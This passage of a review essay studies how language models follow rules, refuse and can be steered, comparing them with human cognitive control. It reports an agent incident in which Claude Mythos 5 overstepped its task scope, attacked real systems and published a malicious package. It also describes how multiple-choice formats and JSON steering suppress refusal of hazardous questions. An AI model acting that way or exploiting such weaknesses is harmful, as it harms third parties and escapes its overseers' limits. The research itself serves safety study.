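To show something like goal neglect, an experiment also has to check whether the model can still state the rule it has broken. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, did this with seven models. Each conversation began with one lasting rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and continued with related questions. At a chosen turn, the researchers made two copies of the conversation, then asked the next question in one and asked the model to restate the rule in the other. In 88.6 per cent of the failures, the model restated the rule correctly.

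However, the models failed only about 79 of 875 tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was responsible for more than half of those failures. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had none. The average success rate barely changed as the conversations grew longer, from 90.9 per cent at turn 3 to 90.0 per cent at turn 12. The experiment is good evidence that models can know a rule without applying it, but it gives little evidence that load is the cause.

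Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, found a stronger effect with a different kind of pressure. Models drafted research proposals under five to eight fixed constraints, such as a budget, while the user kept asking them to make the proposal more novel or add a component. The models could restate the constraints almost perfectly, but between 7.9 and 93.4 per cent of their final proposals, depending on the model, stretched or broke at least one. Adherence was lower than when the user just said "Continue" for the same number of turns, so the requests for improvement reduced adherence more than the length of the conversation did.

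Those percentages come from a judge model, a language model that grades the answers. A second judge model put the range at 42.1 to 98.7 per cent. Most of the cases the first judge counted were mild, but human raters found outright violations in 36.6 per cent of the proposals they checked from conversations with this pressure, compared with 7.7 per cent of those written in one go. Judge models can also overrate answers. In work by Harada and colleagues that Kutomanov reviews, a judge model put success with ten instructions at 66 per cent, while a program that checked the answers put it at 21 per cent.

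It is not yet clear which rules are most likely to fail. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026), agents investigated a website fault under eight formatting rules, some requiring things and others forbidding them. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73 per cent of the time at turn 5 and 33 per cent at turn 16, but it included a required incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules, however long the conversation was.

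Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, found nearly the opposite when models had to answer extra questions while following a formatting rule. The models mostly followed prohibitions, such as using no commas, but often left out a required closing phrase. Adding one arithmetic problem lowered one model's success at including that phrase by 50 percentage points, although the study used only six test prompts for each type of rule.

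The two results may be compatible. In Gamage's conversations, the model's earlier replies would already contain the incident number, so the model could continue the pattern, whereas the ban on bullet points went against a strong habit of using them in reports. Mittal's models wrote a single answer, so they had no earlier replies to imitate. If this is right, whether a model keeps to a rule depends less on whether the rule requires or forbids something than on how strong the competing habit is and whether the context contains examples of the rule being followed. An experiment could test this by deleting the incident number from the earlier replies.

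Reminders often improve compliance. Gamage reports that restating the rules before they start to fail restores compliance, and Kutomanov describes a 2024 study in which repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised it by 22.3 percentage points. Mittal restored compliance to 90–100 per cent by making the instruction more prominent and adding a reminder, but the new prompt also left out one of the tasks, which probably explains some of the gain. Only some models improved when Kruthof had them review the original constraints midway. A reminder can make a rule easier to find, but it may not be enough when the user keeps asking for something that conflicts with the rule.

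### Load in a brain and in a context window

In both people and models, being able to state a rule is poor evidence that the rule will control behaviour. Participants in the experiment by Duncan and colleagues recalled 65 per cent of the rules they neglected, and models restated 88.6 per cent, but these figures measure different things. The participants had to retrieve the rules from memory, whereas a model usually has the text of the rule in its context and can copy it.

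Load also differs between people and models. Kutomanov cites a standard estimate that people can hold only about four items in short-term memory, and an item that slips out may be lost. Text in a model's context window stays unchanged, but the model has to use the relevant parts and disregard the rest each time it generates a token. It can fail at this even when the text gets no longer. In another study that Kutomanov reviews, models read a stream of updates and had to report the latest value of each item. With the length held constant, one model's accuracy fell from almost 100 per cent for two items to below 5 per cent for 46. This is closer to human memory load than padding is, because the difficulty comes from items competing with one another.

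The most distinctive feature of goal neglect is that rules interfere even when people know they don't need them. An easy way to test this in models would be to give them 20 rules, tell them that only five apply, and compare the results with those of models given only the five. In the experiments on many instructions, all the rules applied. Gamage came closest to this test by adding about 20 tool descriptions to the context, which made some models break more rules although it added no new ones. In two models, neutral text of similar length did much less damage, so the content of the added text seems to matter more than its length.

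### What a controller with its own capacity would change

A separate controller could keep the rules in its own memory and check each draft answer against one rule at a time, without reading the rest of the conversation. Control and memory appear to share capacity in people, but engineers don't have to copy that arrangement. This would largely solve the controller's load problem for rules that a program can check, because a program can find a bullet point as easily at turn 16 as at turn 5.

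A controller that is itself a language model would gain less. Its errors would accumulate over a long list of rules. If it received the whole rulebook and conversation at once, it would also be under the same load as the generator.

Finding a broken rule also doesn't produce a better answer, because the generator has to write another draft under the same load. Suppose the generator satisfies all eight rules 5.7 per cent of the time. With a perfect checker and five independent attempts, it would produce an acceptable draft only about 25 per cent of the time. Vasileva found that allowing five attempts, or letting models correct their own work, postponed the collapse by only one or two rules. The controller can always enforce a prohibition by withholding the answer, though this makes the system less useful. But withholding an answer can't meet a requirement, such as including the right warning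 in every answer about a medicine.

Aims that the model has to infer are harder for a controller to detect. A controller that reads only the user's last message would get a neutral question, like those Fu and colleagues used. To recognise the aim from the whole text, it would need much of the generator's ability to combine information, and a more reliable judgement of harm. Checking the draft answer looks more promising, because an answer that serves a harmful aim will often reveal that aim and is much shorter than the whole text.

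Separate capacity also helps only if something other than the generator decides when the controller runs. Some agents choose when to consult a rulebook or call a checking tool. "Check before acting" is then one of many instructions, and under load the agent may fail to follow it even though it can still repeat it. The check has to run on every answer or action, whether or not the generator calls it.

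## Conflict: control when a rule opposes the habitual response

Control can fail even when a model has only one short rule to follow, if that rule opposes a strong habit. Refusing a request often involves this conflict, because the rule forbids the continuation that would otherwise be most likely.

### How psychologists measure conflict

In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed colour word. Psychologists compare trials where the word and ink conflict, such as "red" printed in green, with trials where they agree. The loss of speed or accuracy on conflicting trials is called the conflict cost.

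The flanker task creates conflict with neighbouring symbols. In the version described in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), people press one key if the middle letter of a string is X or C and another if it is B or V. In "XXCXX", every letter is assigned to the same key. In "BBCBB", the outer letters are assigned to the wrong one. The mismatch slows people down, but they still respond correctly about 93 to 96 per cent of the time.

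According to the conflict-monitoring hypothesis, the anterior cingulate cortex detects the conflict and signals the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, to resolve it. The extra control should last briefly, so a conflicting trial should be easier if it follows another conflicting trial. This is called conflict adaptation.

Brain scans fit the hypothesis well. *Distinct Roles for the Anterior Cingulate and Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortices* (Boschin, Brkic and colleagues, 2016) reviews studies in which the cingulate was more active on conflicting trials, especially when the previous trial had been easy. High cingulate activity also predicted good adaptation on the next trial, when the dorsolateral cortex became more active.

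### Lesion tests of conflict monitoring

If the cingulate is needed to detect conflict, people with damage there should do badly on the Stroop task. Cipolotti and colleagues tested this prediction in 176 patients, 102 with frontal damage and 74 with posterior damage. The patients had two minutes to name the ink colours of 112 words, each printed in a colour that conflicted with the word. Those with left frontal damage did worse than those with right frontal or posterior damage. A network model linked low scores to areas on the outer side of the left frontal lobe but not to the cingulate. Cipolotti and colleagues also argue that the idea of a conflict detector is circular.

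Such a result could just mean that too few patients had cingulate damage. To check, the researchers looked at how many words beginning with S the same patients could produce. Low scores were linked to damage in the middle of the frontal lobes, including the cingulate, so the sample could reveal such a link.

The study does not fully rule out the hypothesis. Every patient had damage on only one side of the brain, so the cingulate on the other side may have compensated. Cipolotti and colleagues cite an earlier study of 15 patients who had surgery on both sides of the cingulate, in which patients with larger lesions tended to do worse on the Stroop test. The test also had no easy trials for comparison, so its scores combine the effect of conflict with general naming speed.

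Boschin and colleagues measured how conflict affected performance separately from how people adapted to it, but they tested only six patients, three with cingulate damage and three with dorsolateral damage. Participants matched a coloured shape to one of three others, by colour or by shape, and used feedback to work out which rule currently applied. On conflicting trials, one option matched the colour and another matched the shape. Healthy people were about 9 per cent slower on these trials. They were about 4 per cent faster on a conflicting trial that followed another conflicting trial than on one that followed an easy trial.

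Neither kind of damage changed the conflict cost. Patients with dorsolateral damage no longer adapted after a conflict, while the cingulate group showed no significant loss of adaptation. With three patients in each group, this is weak evidence for a difference between the two regions. The dorsolateral result was significant (p = 0.035) on a one-tailed test, which the researchers chose because earlier work on monkeys had predicted the direction of the effect. The two-tailed test they used for the cingulate group would have given about 0.07. The best evidence for the result is that monkeys with more precise lesions had shown the same pattern on the same task. But the task rewarded both rules equally, so neither rule was a habit like reading.

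Lesion studies make it doubtful that the cingulate is essential, although the scans alone would have suggested that it was. Similarly, a language model may have an activation that rises whenever a request conflicts with a rule. This may be a good input for a controller's detector, which only needs a reliable signal. But changing the activation might not change the answer, and then it would be useless as a target for the actuator. Only an intervention such as ablation or steering can show whether the activation affects the answer.

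### When people choose not to exert control

In these experiments, researchers tell people when to exert control. Dixon and Christoff (2012), in *The Decision to Engage Cognitive Control Is Driven by Expected Reward-Value*, instead let 16 people choose. Participants first practised one response, such as reading the word in a Stroop task, until it became automatic. They could then give either that response or one that required control, such as naming the ink colour, and a screen showed how much each would pay.

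People rarely exerted control when it paid no more than the automatic response, but they often did when it paid 50 cents or a dollar and the automatic response paid 25 cents. They chose control less often in the Stroop task, which many found the hardest, than in a card-sorting task. The pattern of their answers suggested that in the Stroop task they had deliberately taken the easier option, rather than tried to exert control and failed.

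The experiment shows that someone who doesn't restrain a habit may be able to but avoid the effort because it brings no reward. A test that gives clear instructions and a reason to obey them measures what people can do, which may differ from what they will do when the habitual response is rewarded just as well.

### Stroop and flanker tasks in language models

In 2025, de Langis and colleagues gave the letter version of the flanker task to six openly available models with 7 to 72 billion weights. The models were almost perfect when all the letters agreed, but only about 40 to 60 per cent correct when the outer letters conflicted with the middle one. Guessing between the two possible answers would produce roughly the same score on those trials, while always following the outer letters would score zero. The researchers suggest that the models may have had trouble inhibiting a response or identifying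 which letter was in the centre. They left out reasoning models because the original task makes people respond too quickly to deliberate.

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, tested 54 open models, the largest with 141 billion weights. In their Stroop task, the prompt contains a colour word and a label giving its ink colour, and the model has to answer with the label. Average accuracy fell from 92.6 per cent when the word and label agreed to 55.5 per cent when they conflicted. Among people who had done the original task, it fell only from 97.6 to 92.5 per cent. On conflicting trials, models answered with the word 37.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.2 per cent for people. Most of the models' errors were thus the kind the task is designed to provoke.

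Larger models did much better. Across all 54 models, the conflict effect was 32 percentage points larger than in people. In the nine models with at least 27 billion weights, it was only 4.3 points larger, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.1 points smaller to 14.2 larger. These models may be no more distractible than people on this task. On average, they still answered with the word itself 8.9 points more often than people did, but only four of the nine showed this excess.

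The flanker results are harder to interpret because only 18 of the 54 models scored reliably above chance even when all the symbols agreed. Among those 18, conflict increased errors by about 32 points more than it did in people. In a third task, go/no-go, the model had to respond to one colour and withhold its response to another. None of the nine largest models ever responded when it should have held back, whereas people did so 21 per cent of the time.

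### What the text versions measure

People make mistakes in the go/no-go task partly because they have to respond quickly. The models had no deadline, so a perfect score does not show that they are better at withholding a response. Hou and colleagues also did not test people on the text versions, so some of the gap between people and models could come from the difference in format.

Turning the Stroop task into text may remove the original conflict, which arises because people have practised reading words far more than naming colours. In the text version, the word and the ink colour are both given as words in a prompt, and it is not obvious why repeating one should be more habitual than repeating the other. A model that answers with the word instead of the colour may have misunderstood the task rather than failed to override a habit. The easy trials can't rule this out, because the word and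 the colour match, so repeating the word is also correct.

Models that process images can do the task with real coloured words. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites work by Luo and colleagues that found many such models perform worse when a word and its colour conflict, so the effect does not depend on replacing the ink colour with a label.

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) uses a conflict that comes more naturally to a language model. The prompt gives a familiar word a new meaning, and the experiment measures how much the old meaning interferes. On a scale based on log probabilities, interference averaged 1.16 when the new meaning was the opposite of the old one and 3.97 when it was arbitrary. Interference was also higher when the new meaning appeared as a rule in a game (3.15) than when it appeared in a technical document (1.75). A rule's wording and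 setting may therefore affect how well it overrides a habit.

If Stroop, flanker and go/no-go all measured one general capacity for control in models, a model's scores on two of them should help predict its score on the third. Hou and colleagues tested this idea across all 13 of their tasks, grouped by the abilities psychologists associate with them. A model's scores on other tasks in the same group did not reliably improve predictions, and about 15 per cent of random groupings did at least as well. A good Stroop score is therefore poor evidence that a model will refuse when it should. It is better to study cases where a rule restricts what the model may do and conflicts with the response it would otherwise give.

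### The momentum of earlier actions

An agent's own earlier actions can become a habit that competes with a rule. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found evidence of this when it analysed a set of cybersecurity incidents in September 2026. Several models were doing simulated hacking exercises when a configuration error gave them internet access, and they attacked real systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository.

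The researchers replayed this run from points close to the harmful actions and inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the message was the last thing in the context, the model stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays. It stopped in 55 per cent when it had taken one more turn after the message, 45 per cent after two turns and 40 per cent after three. Without the message, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it analysed in depth.

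Each extra turn also moved the message further from the end of the context, so distance might explain some of the decline. Other experiments suggest that the model's own activity also matters. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), agents exploring a maze imitated their earlier actions whether or not those actions were good. The quality of the first four steps affected the next 60, even when the agents could see only their recent history.

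*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) largely avoids the problem of distance. The researchers cut off a model's reasoning at different points, added a sentence saying that its second-choice action was correct, and made it choose immediately. The further the reasoning had gone, the less the sentence changed the choice (a correlation of −0.44). Some of this resistance may be sensible, since a model that has reasoned for longer may have better grounds for its first choice, but it could also make late corrections less effective.

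Training can strengthen the habit too. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced an agent's task partway through and left the rest of the context unchanged. The agent often still took the action that suited the old task, and it did so more often as its training on examples progressed.

In the Mythos 5 incident, the context seems to have affected the model's judgement as well as its actions. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence to a separate copy of the model, the copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly reached that conclusion in its written reasoning for only about 1 per cent of its actions. A detector that reads the whole history might be misled in the same way, which is a reason to have it judge some evidence separately.

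Recognising that the target might be real did not necessarily make the model hold back. At one point in the run, clearer evidence raised the share of replays in which the model said this from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time with or without that evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays.

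Newer models seem less prone to such behaviour. In simulated exercises based on the incidents, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in about a third of runs, compared with 82 per cent for Mythos 5. The simulations were designed to provoke such actions, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use.

### When the answer format competes with refusal

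A short formatting instruction can also conflict with a model's tendency to refuse. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two models 3,668 questions that test hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each in both open and multiple-choice form. The models refused many of the open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones, and they often chose the correct answer to questions they had refused in open form.

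The main cause was the instruction to reply with only a letter, not the answer options. For questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused in open form, the probability that its answer began with a typical refusal word was still about 0.34 to 0.52 when the prompt only presented the question as multiple choice. Adding the instruction lowered the probability to about 0.05.

Some of this drop is expected when a model follows the format, because none of the permitted letters expresses a refusal. But the model's internal processing also differed between the two formats. With an open question, the probability of a refusal rose gradually from about the 11th of its 32 layers. With a multiple-choice question, it stayed near zero, and the correct letter became much more likely between layers 15 and 18. Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that a fast process for choosing a letter suppresses a slower one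 that produces refusals.

This resembles the race between acting and stopping in the stop-signal task, but the timing fits only partly. At layer 11, before the correct letter became likely, the activations for multiple-choice questions aligned with the refusal direction only about a third as strongly as those for the same questions in open form. The multiple-choice format had apparently weakened refusal by then, which looks more like a trigger failure than a stopping process that finishes too late.

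To test whether choosing a letter also suppresses refusal, the researchers switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of a refusal word rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05, while switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. So choosing a letter does compete with refusing, but removing these heads restored only a small part of the refusal seen with open questions. In the other model, Qwen3-8B, refusal did not return. Both models are small, so the mechanism may differ in larger ones.

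A multiple-choice exam can show whether a model has dangerous knowledge, but not whether it would refuse to explain it. Developers need to test a controller with the output formats users will request, because a strict format may leave no acceptable way to refuse.

### Permission to stop

Instructions can also make stopping more acceptable, much as Dixon and Christoff made control more attractive by paying for it. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents lost access to its assigned target and looked for others. In replays, the researchers told it that it could end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It always did so within four turns of losing the target. When they replayed the run from a later point, after the model had begun to consider whether its surroundings were real, it gave up within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time. This decline is consistent with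 momentum having built up, though the two situations also differed in other ways.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on 97 analytical tasks, some of which they should abandon because a necessary condition has failed. New instructions gave the agents permission to stop by stating that a justified stop counted as completing the task and that continuing wrongly would earn no credit. With these instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stopped in 79 per cent of the cases that required it, up from 23 per cent, but correctly continued in only 67 per cent of the others, down from 82 per cent. Twelve of the 13 agents tested still stopped in fewer than half of the cases where they should have, so pressure to finish does not fully explain their failure to stop.

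Whether such an instruction helps depends on how often stopping is right. If wrongly stopping and wrongly continuing are equally harmful, the instruction would improve GPT-6 Astra's results overall only when more than about one task in five required it to stop. If stopping is rarely necessary, the extra caution would cause more errors than it prevents, so it would help only if wrongly continuing did much more harm than wrongly stopping.

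## Steering: adding control signals to a running model

An instruction that lets an agent stop is still only text, and the model may give it little weight. Whoever runs the model can instead use steering, which changes the activations directly by adding a direction linked to some behaviour while the model writes. Steering could therefore serve as a controller's actuator.

### The arithmetic of a push

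The basic operation is

h′ = h + αr

Here h is the activation at a given layer and token, r is a direction vector of length one, and α is the strength. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) explains that the size of α determines how hard the operation pushes and its sign determines which way.

In the earlier example with two numbers per activation, harmless requests averaged (1, 1), harmful ones averaged (5, 4), and the refusal direction r was (0.8, 0.6). Adding 5r to the harmless average gives (5, 4), which is the harmful average. The later layers then receive what they would receive for a typical harmful request, so the model will probably refuse. Adding 0.5r gives (1.4, 1.3), which is still close to the other harmless requests.

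A small push does little because the refusal still scores below the alternatives. Suppose the model has only two candidate tokens, one that begins an answer and one that begins a refusal, and the output head scores the answer token 4 points higher. The refusal then has a probability of 1.8 per cent. Narrowing the gap by 1 point raises this to 4.7 per cent, which few users would notice. A shift of 6 points puts the refusal 2 points ahead and raises its probability to 88 per cent. A push that is strong enough for one request can therefore be too weak for another that starts with a wider gap.

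Adding 50r gives (41, 31), which extends about eight times as far along r as the harmful average does. The later layers never received anything like this in training. They typically rescale each activation to a standard size before using it, so a huge steering signal shrinks the information about the request's topic, grammar and language to almost nothing. The text may then become repetitive or stop making sense. A model with a built-in control channel could avoid some of this damage, because its training includes the control signals.

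### Steering compared with prompting

Developers can also change a model's behaviour by asking for it in the prompt or by training the model further, which is called finetuning. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared all three approaches on two sizes of Google's Gemma-2 model. Each task used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which the model had to work into its answers to unrelated instructions. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it addressed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

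score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 combine to 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. Steering that puts the bridge in every sentence but ruins the grammar therefore scores zero.

Prompting did best and finetuning came second. Only one steering method, which the researchers had developed themselves, was competitive with these two. Sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features that ideally have one meaning each, did worse than a simple difference of averages. But methods that read activations did best at detecting whether a text contained a concept. In these models at least, activations seem more useful for detecting concepts than for controlling what the model does.

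Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this comparison was unfair to sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled examples to choose and name the features, steering performed nearly as well as a standard finetuning method. A broader comparison still favours prompting. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on the same two sizes of Gemma-2 and also measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, social bias, refusal and other behaviour. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without also causing worse side effects. Side effects generally grew as the steering got stronger. When the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the concept often still appeared, but the answers tended to become less relevant and less fluent.

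In these comparisons, nobody tried to make the model ignore the prompt, but a controller has to work even when the user's text opposes it. Steering may have an advantage here because text cannot delete the added vector. The benchmarks do not measure this advantage, and it may be small because text can still change the activation to which the vector is added.

Steering for a harmless purpose can also weaken refusal. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering models towards JSON, a data format, lowered their refusals of harmful requests from 85 to 75 per cent in Llama-2-7B, from 85 to 70 per cent in Gemma-7B, and from 25 to 23 per cent in Llama-3-8B. Epifantsev and colleagues had found that asking for a strict answer format suppresses refusal, and steering the activations towards a format seems to have a similar effect. An operator who steers a model for style would need to retest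 its safeguards.

### A floor instead of a push

A constant control signal changes every answer, including those that need no correction. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) proposes activation capping, which changes an activation only when its value along one direction falls too low.

They found the direction by having three open models play up to 275 roles, such as a ghost or a consultant. They averaged the activations for answers in which a model fully adopted a role, then subtracted this from the average for the model's ordinary answers as a helpful assistant, and called the difference the "Assistant Axis". In conversations that resembled therapy, or that pressed a model about its own nature, the activations drifted away from the assistant end. Harmful answers were more common when the activations were far from that end, although the correlation was moderate (0.39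 to 0.52).

Capping puts a floor, τ, under the activation's position on the axis, v:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length 1 and the floor is 3. An activation that extends 5 along the axis is already 2 above the floor, so the operation leaves it unchanged. An activation that extends only 1 is 2 below the floor, so the operation adds 2v to lift it to 3. The comparison with the floor is the detector and trigger, and the addition is the actuator.

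Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of the positions they recorded across ordinary and role-playing answers. This was close to the average position of an ordinary assistant answer, so the cap probably shifts many ordinary answers too. The cap helped only when they applied it at several layers at once. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen3-32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

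With these settings, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a harmful character. Scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, which is an unusually good result for steering. However, the three original models had given harmful answers to such prompts 65 to 89 per cent of the time, so a 60 per cent cut still leaves about 26 to 36 per cent. The researchers also chose the settings using the same kinds of test, so the benefit may be smaller on new prompts.

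The ability tests are a poor measure of over-refusal because they were not designed to include harmless requests that look dangerous. The results were more encouraging in a separate experiment, where Lu and colleagues added a constant push towards the assistant end. The models usually engaged with the question and turned towards a harmless answer, and refusals rose only slightly in some models. An actuator that redirects answers in this way inconveniences users less than one that can only refuse.

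### A floor set in English

Lu and colleagues based the floor on measurements of the model's normal state in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the measurement in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. The ordinary assistant state was above the English floor in English but below it in the other 30 languages, generally by more in languages with less text on the web. A floor set in English would therefore treat ordinary Swahili answers as if the model had drifted out of character.

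Yoo and colleagues calculated this from the positions of the activations, without running the cap in the other languages. The extra push might damage ordinary answers or make the model safer where its training was weakest. Either way, the cap would no longer leave normal answers mostly alone, which was its main advantage over a constant push.

The axis itself also varied by language. Its cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 in Spanish to 0.378 in Swahili, compared with 0.969 between two separate English measurements. Pushing an activation 10 units along the English axis therefore moves it about 9.1 units along the Spanish axis but only 3.8 along the Swahili one. In each case, the rest of the movement is perpendicular to that language's axis.

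English steering worked fairly well in other languages, although these angles suggested it would work poorly in many of them. Across nine languages, strong steering towards the assistant end reduced the share of answers that clearly helped with harmful requests from 51 to 23 per cent. A language's own axis did slightly better than the English one, but the difference was statistically significant at only one strength, where it was 1.8 percentage points. So the direction seems to transfer between languages better than the floor. Developers could set a separate floor for each language, but would then have to decide which floor applies when a user mixes languages.

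Steering can also change which language the model writes in. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, used sparse autoencoders to find features associated with harmful answers, harmless answers and particular languages. In Hindi, switching off the five features most associated with harmful answers made all three models safer, but Llama and Qwen also shifted away from Hindi, while Gemma did not. The directions of the harm features were more similar to those of the Hindi features in Llama and Qwen (similarities of 0.52 and 0.54) than in Gemma (0.04).

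In the most extreme case, replacing Vietnamese safety features with Chinese ones in Qwen reduced harmful answers by 4 percentage points but cut the share of lines written in Vietnamese by 61 points. Steering did much less damage at a layer of Llama where the overlap was low. There, strengthening features associated with harmless answers reduced harmful answers in German by 12 points and the share of lines written in German by about 6 points, and 92 per cent of answers remained highly fluent.

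Developers can calculate this overlap before steering, so it could be an easy way to predict side effects. But the evidence that it predicts them comes from only a few interventions, which differed in model, layer and language.

### Restarting refusal in the middle of an answer

Safety training mostly teaches models to refuse at the start of a reply, and they can fail to refuse once a harmful answer has begun. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-9B the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer and let it continue. The model refused at most 1.3 per cent of the time.

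At regular intervals while the model is answering, a program makes a temporary copy of the conversation, reinserts the assistant header (the formatting tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn), and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the program ends the original answer and shows the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and the answer continues. With this check, Gemma-2-9B refused 79 to 94 per cent of harmful requests across four sets. The operator adds this control signal while the model is running, but as ordinary input rather than as a vector.

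Zhang and colleagues tracked seven features linked to refusal inside the model during one harmful answer. The features were almost inactive while the answer continued and became active when the header appeared, after which the model refused. The test used a single prompt, and the tool that extracted the features had been trained on a version of the model without chat training, so the result illustrates the effect but doesn't show how general it is.

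The pattern resembles the trigger failures in patients with right inferior frontal damage, whose stopping process often did not start but seemed to work when it did. In the model, too, refusal is still available, and an outside signal can start it. But the patients heard a distinct tone as the signal to stop, and they may have failed to register it. A harmful answer contains no such signal, and the evidence of harm builds up as the text gets longer.

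It is also unclear whether the model has already judged its answer to be harmful before the header appears. Zhang and colleagues think it has, and that the header "unlocks" this judgement. They trained probes on activations at the header and at the last token of the answer. The header probes were consistently more accurate, at over 99.5 per cent. But a header token collects information from all the earlier text through attention, so it may cause the model to make a judgement it had not yet made. In that case, the detector failed to run, and calling this a trigger failure would be misleading. The remedy is the same either way, because a program that inserts the header on a schedule does not rely on the model to start the check.

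In a second version, a probe reads the activations at the header and ends the answer if it detects harm. It stopped nearly 100 per cent of harmful answers, even in a DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse when given the header alone. That model apparently had a good enough internal signal for a detector but no reliable actuator, which the researchers added by letting the probe end the answer.

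The probe also kept working fairly well after the model was changed. After 1,000 steps of finetuning on harmless data, it still stopped more than 99 per cent of harmful answers in Gemma-2-9B, and after finetuning on harmful data it stopped about 90 per cent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone who runs their own copy of the model can leave the check out.

### How precisely steering controls refusal

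Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, made a model refuse more harmful requests by steering whole groups of features. They grouped the model's sparse-autoencoder features into 270 "parcels", by analogy with brain regions. Parcels labelled as moral evaluation and refusal were more active when the model refused harmful requests, and parcels labelled as concrete action were more active when it failed to refuse. Strengthening the moral evaluation and refusal parcels while weakening the concrete action parcels raised Gemma2-2B's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 38.3 to 98.6 per cent. The method could add little where refusal was already close to 100 per cent.

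Sun and colleagues conclude that the model had represented the harm but that control over its behaviour had failed. This agrees with evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, though the conclusion depends on verbal labels for the parcels. The 2-billion-weight model also seems to have been the version without chat training, unlike the larger Gemma model in the same study. If so, steering made a model refuse when it had never been taught to do so consistently. That is impressive, but it differs from repairing a safeguard. The gain also has to be weighed against refusals of harmless requests.

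An operator may be able to make a model refuse often without being able to set refusal to a chosen level. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, tested whether changing activations at no more than eight places in Qwen3-1.7B could provide this finer control. The intervention was meant to move a score that compared the probabilities of refusing and complying words just before the model answered. In all 48 tests, a stronger intervention moved the score steadily in the intended direction. At the planned strength, however, the score did not come close enough to its target value in any of eight runs, with any of three methods for choosing the places. When Zhang applied the opposite intervention to prompts that already had the target score, it never brought the score most of the way back to its starting level.

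Adjusting the strength with a feedback loop helped only somewhat. It reached between 12 and 22 of 40 targets, depending on the method, and 10 of the 40 had needed no adjustment. An operator could move the model's behavior in the right direction but couldn't predict where it would end up.

Zhang also tested whether interventions carried over to new multiple-choice questions. The intervention produced about 99 per cent of the intended change when he kept the same places but recalculated the strengths from the desired results for the new questions, and about 2 per cent when he kept everything fixed. A deployed controller cannot recalculate the strengths this way, because it does not have the desired results in advance.

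Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, studied steering that weakens refusal in three open models. They found that refusal was not concentrated in a few experts, a pattern that might have given steering a more precise target. A direction taken from a single expert could reproduce much of the steering's effect, but the best expert was often not in the layer where ordinary steering worked best. Experts that the router chose more often for harmful requests were also a poor guide to which directions would work. Such experts may recognise dangerous topics without contributing much to refusals.

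Steering through an expert at the layer chosen for ordinary steering became less effective when the prompt contained safety instructions. Marbut and colleagues suggest that refusal learned in training works through experts, while refusal that depends on the instructions works through attention. If so, a controller that acted only through experts could miss part of the refusal mechanism.

### The cost to harmless requests

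A constant push towards refusal applies equally to a request for a poison and a question about cleaning products. *PatchBench* (2026) uses this kind of steering as a comparison and reports that it can produce high refusal rates on harmful prompts but noticeably worsens responses to harmless ones. The steering strength therefore had to be a compromise between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones well.

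Because harmful requests are rare, this is a poor trade-off. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and steering raises the refusal rate from 90 to 99 per cent for harmful requests and from 1 to 5 per cent for harmless ones. Steering then refuses 444 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one. Raising α further would make this ratio worse if the model already refuses nearly all harmful requests but could still refuse many more harmless ones.

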